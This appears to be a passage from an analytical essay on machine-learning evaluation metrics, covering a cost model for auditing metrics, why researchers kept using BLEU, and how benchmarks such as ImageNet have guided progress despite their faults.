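In an invented example, a laboratory is willing to spend ten researcher-months on an improvement of one standard deviation. A better metric would raise r from 0.2 to 0.5, which is worth 4.6 researcher-months per round. An audit takes six researcher-months and has a one in four chance of leading to that metric. Its expected benefit is therefore about 1.15 researcher-months per round, and the total exceeds the time spent on the audit in the sixth round.

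If 100 laboratories use the same metric and each chooses once a year, the same audit makes up for the time spent on it in less than three weeks. If the metric is faulty, the laboratories together lose about 460 researcher-months for each year of delay. But the laboratory that runs the audit gets only a hundredth of the benefit, and could reasonably wait for another to do it. This may be one reason simple checks often come late.

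This result depends on how many laboratories adopt the better metric and how much work it takes to use. If only a fifth adopt it, the audit takes about three months to recover the time spent on it, and if none do, that time is never recovered. The calculation also assumes that the new metric takes no more work than the old one. If it needs human ratings that take five researcher-months per round, that exceeds the 4.6 researcher-months gained, even though researchers pick better ideas with it. A weak metric that takes little work can then be the sensible choice.

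Other assumptions probably make the harm estimate too low. The model keeps r constant, although Goodhart's law suggests it will fall. Under a joint normal distribution, the metric is also as reliable for exceptionally high scores as for ordinary ones, but the highest scores may come from systems that exploit its faults. Finally, the model covers only the choice between ideas that someone has already tried, so it leaves out ideas that nobody develops because similar ones scored badly, such as the work on word meanings and syntax that failed to raise BLEU.

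It also treats each round as a separate choice. A laboratory can lose more if it uses a score to train its models, as developers of cell-response models did with squared error, than if it uses the score only to choose between finished models.

### Why exposed metrics survive

Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers keep using BLEU partly to compare their results with earlier papers. A researcher who reports only a new metric must rerun older systems to know whether the new system improves on them. But the survey's own experiments show that BLEU scores from different papers are often not comparable. Where they are, researchers could keep the comparison by reporting BLEU alongside a better metric, which takes almost no extra work once they have the translations.

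Familiarity with a metric can also lead researchers to assume that the size of a difference is meaningful. Most of the surveyed papers described differences in BLEU as "small", "large" or "significant", as if everyone agreed on what a one-point difference meant. Marie and colleagues showed that the size of a difference can mean little. They replaced only one sentence in a system's Japanese-to-English output with the same token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but a significance test found no significant difference between the two outputs.

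Reviewers reinforce the habit of using BLEU. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper because it reported another metric, METEOR, without BLEU. According to Marie and colleagues, some reviewers even ask for other metrics to be removed. An author who drops BLEU therefore takes a personal risk, while the whole field benefits from better evaluation. Marie and colleagues propose a four-point score that reviewers can give a paper's evaluation. A paper earns one point each for using human judgement or a metric better than BLEU, testing significance, avoiding copied scores that aren't comparable, and training and testing all systems on the same data. By this measure, the average quality of evaluation declined over the period.

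BLEU is also much cheaper than human evaluation, but that cannot explain why researchers preferred it to chrF, which costs no more and does not depend on how a program splits text into words.

In other fields, researchers may have had good reason to hesitate before switching metrics, because the evidence for the new ones came mainly from their inventors. Lyu examined 11 earlier works on evaluating anomaly detectors. Four fully independent works criticised point adjustment or the datasets but did not look for flaws in the metrics proposed to replace point adjustment. The studies that tested these replacements by comparing the results of random and real detectors came from people who had proposed one of the metrics or a rival to it. For example, the finding that a random detector gets an affiliation F1 of about 0.7 first appeared in a paper promoting a different metric.

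Validation by a metric's inventors can be sound. In Lyu's independent audit, the replacement metrics failed only when random detectors had several attempts. Inventors have the expertise to test a metric well but little incentive to look for conditions in which it fails.

Independent validation doesn't guarantee adoption either. Of the 108 new translation metrics, 79 came from the annual WMT competition, whose organisers compare all the entries with human judgements. Translation researchers had better independent evidence than researchers in most fields, but they ignored nearly all of the new metrics. This suggests that comparability and reviewers' expectations were larger obstacles in translation than a lack of evidence, although the number of metrics probably also made it harder to agree on one.

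### Benchmarks may help despite their faults

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and that he has studied why they have driven progress anyway.

The magazine gives two historical examples. In 1987, a benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the leading AI methods for turning speech into text could not outperform simple statistical ones. The result helped cause a long period of low interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network clearly beat other programs at classifying the photographs in ImageNet and set off the present boom in deep learning. In both cases, a shared test showed that a less fashionable approach was at least as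 good as the fashionable one. Without such tests, researchers would have had to rely more on reputation and selected examples.

These were large differences between very different approaches, which even a mediocre metric can detect. Machine translation, for example, improved greatly in the years when most papers relied on BLEU. A metric can therefore be good enough to identify a field's major advances and still be unreliable for the small ones in between.

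Another defence is that a benchmark only needs to rank models correctly, even if its scores are wrong. If a new set of questions lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same. Benjamin Recht and colleagues found roughly this in 2019, when they collected new test images for ImageNet by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell noticeably, but the order of the models hardly changed. Years of competition on the same images had apparently not made the ranking meaningless, although Goodhart's law might suggest they would.

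Replication of this kind is good evidence that a result is not due to luck or overfitting to particular test items. It is much weaker evidence that the metric measures what its name suggests, because the new items usually contain the same confounder. For instance, if someone collected a second set of old and new Wikipedia pages, membership attacks that recognise dates would do well again. This is a greater concern when a score is a proxy for something harder to observe, such as robustness or the absence of bias, than it is for ImageNet, where classifying photographs correctly is close to the ability people want to measure.

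The cost model also overestimates the harm if researchers use other evidence besides the score, such as reading translations, looking at images and considering whether a method makes sense. Suppose this other evidence has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, and its errors are independent of the metric's. Combining it with a metric whose r is 0.2 gives a correlation of 0.61, and combining it with one whose r is 0.5 gives 0.69. The better metric then improves the choice among ten ideas by 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for a laboratory that uses only the score. An audit would take about four times as long to break even. Marie and colleagues found that most papers presented no evidence except BLEU, which suggests that researchers often relied on the score much more than this, at least in what they published. We don't know what they looked at privately before choosing a method.

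Nobody can observe what a field would have done with a better metric. Researchers can learn part of the answer by rescoring old systems, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did with image generators and Croce and Hein did with defences against adversarial attacks. If developers saved the systems they rejected, people could rate those too and count how many were better than the ones they chose. Microsoft's developers could have tried this with the translation models they rejected because of low BLEU scores. But nobody can rate the later versions that researchers never built because an early version scored badly, and those may account for most of the loss.
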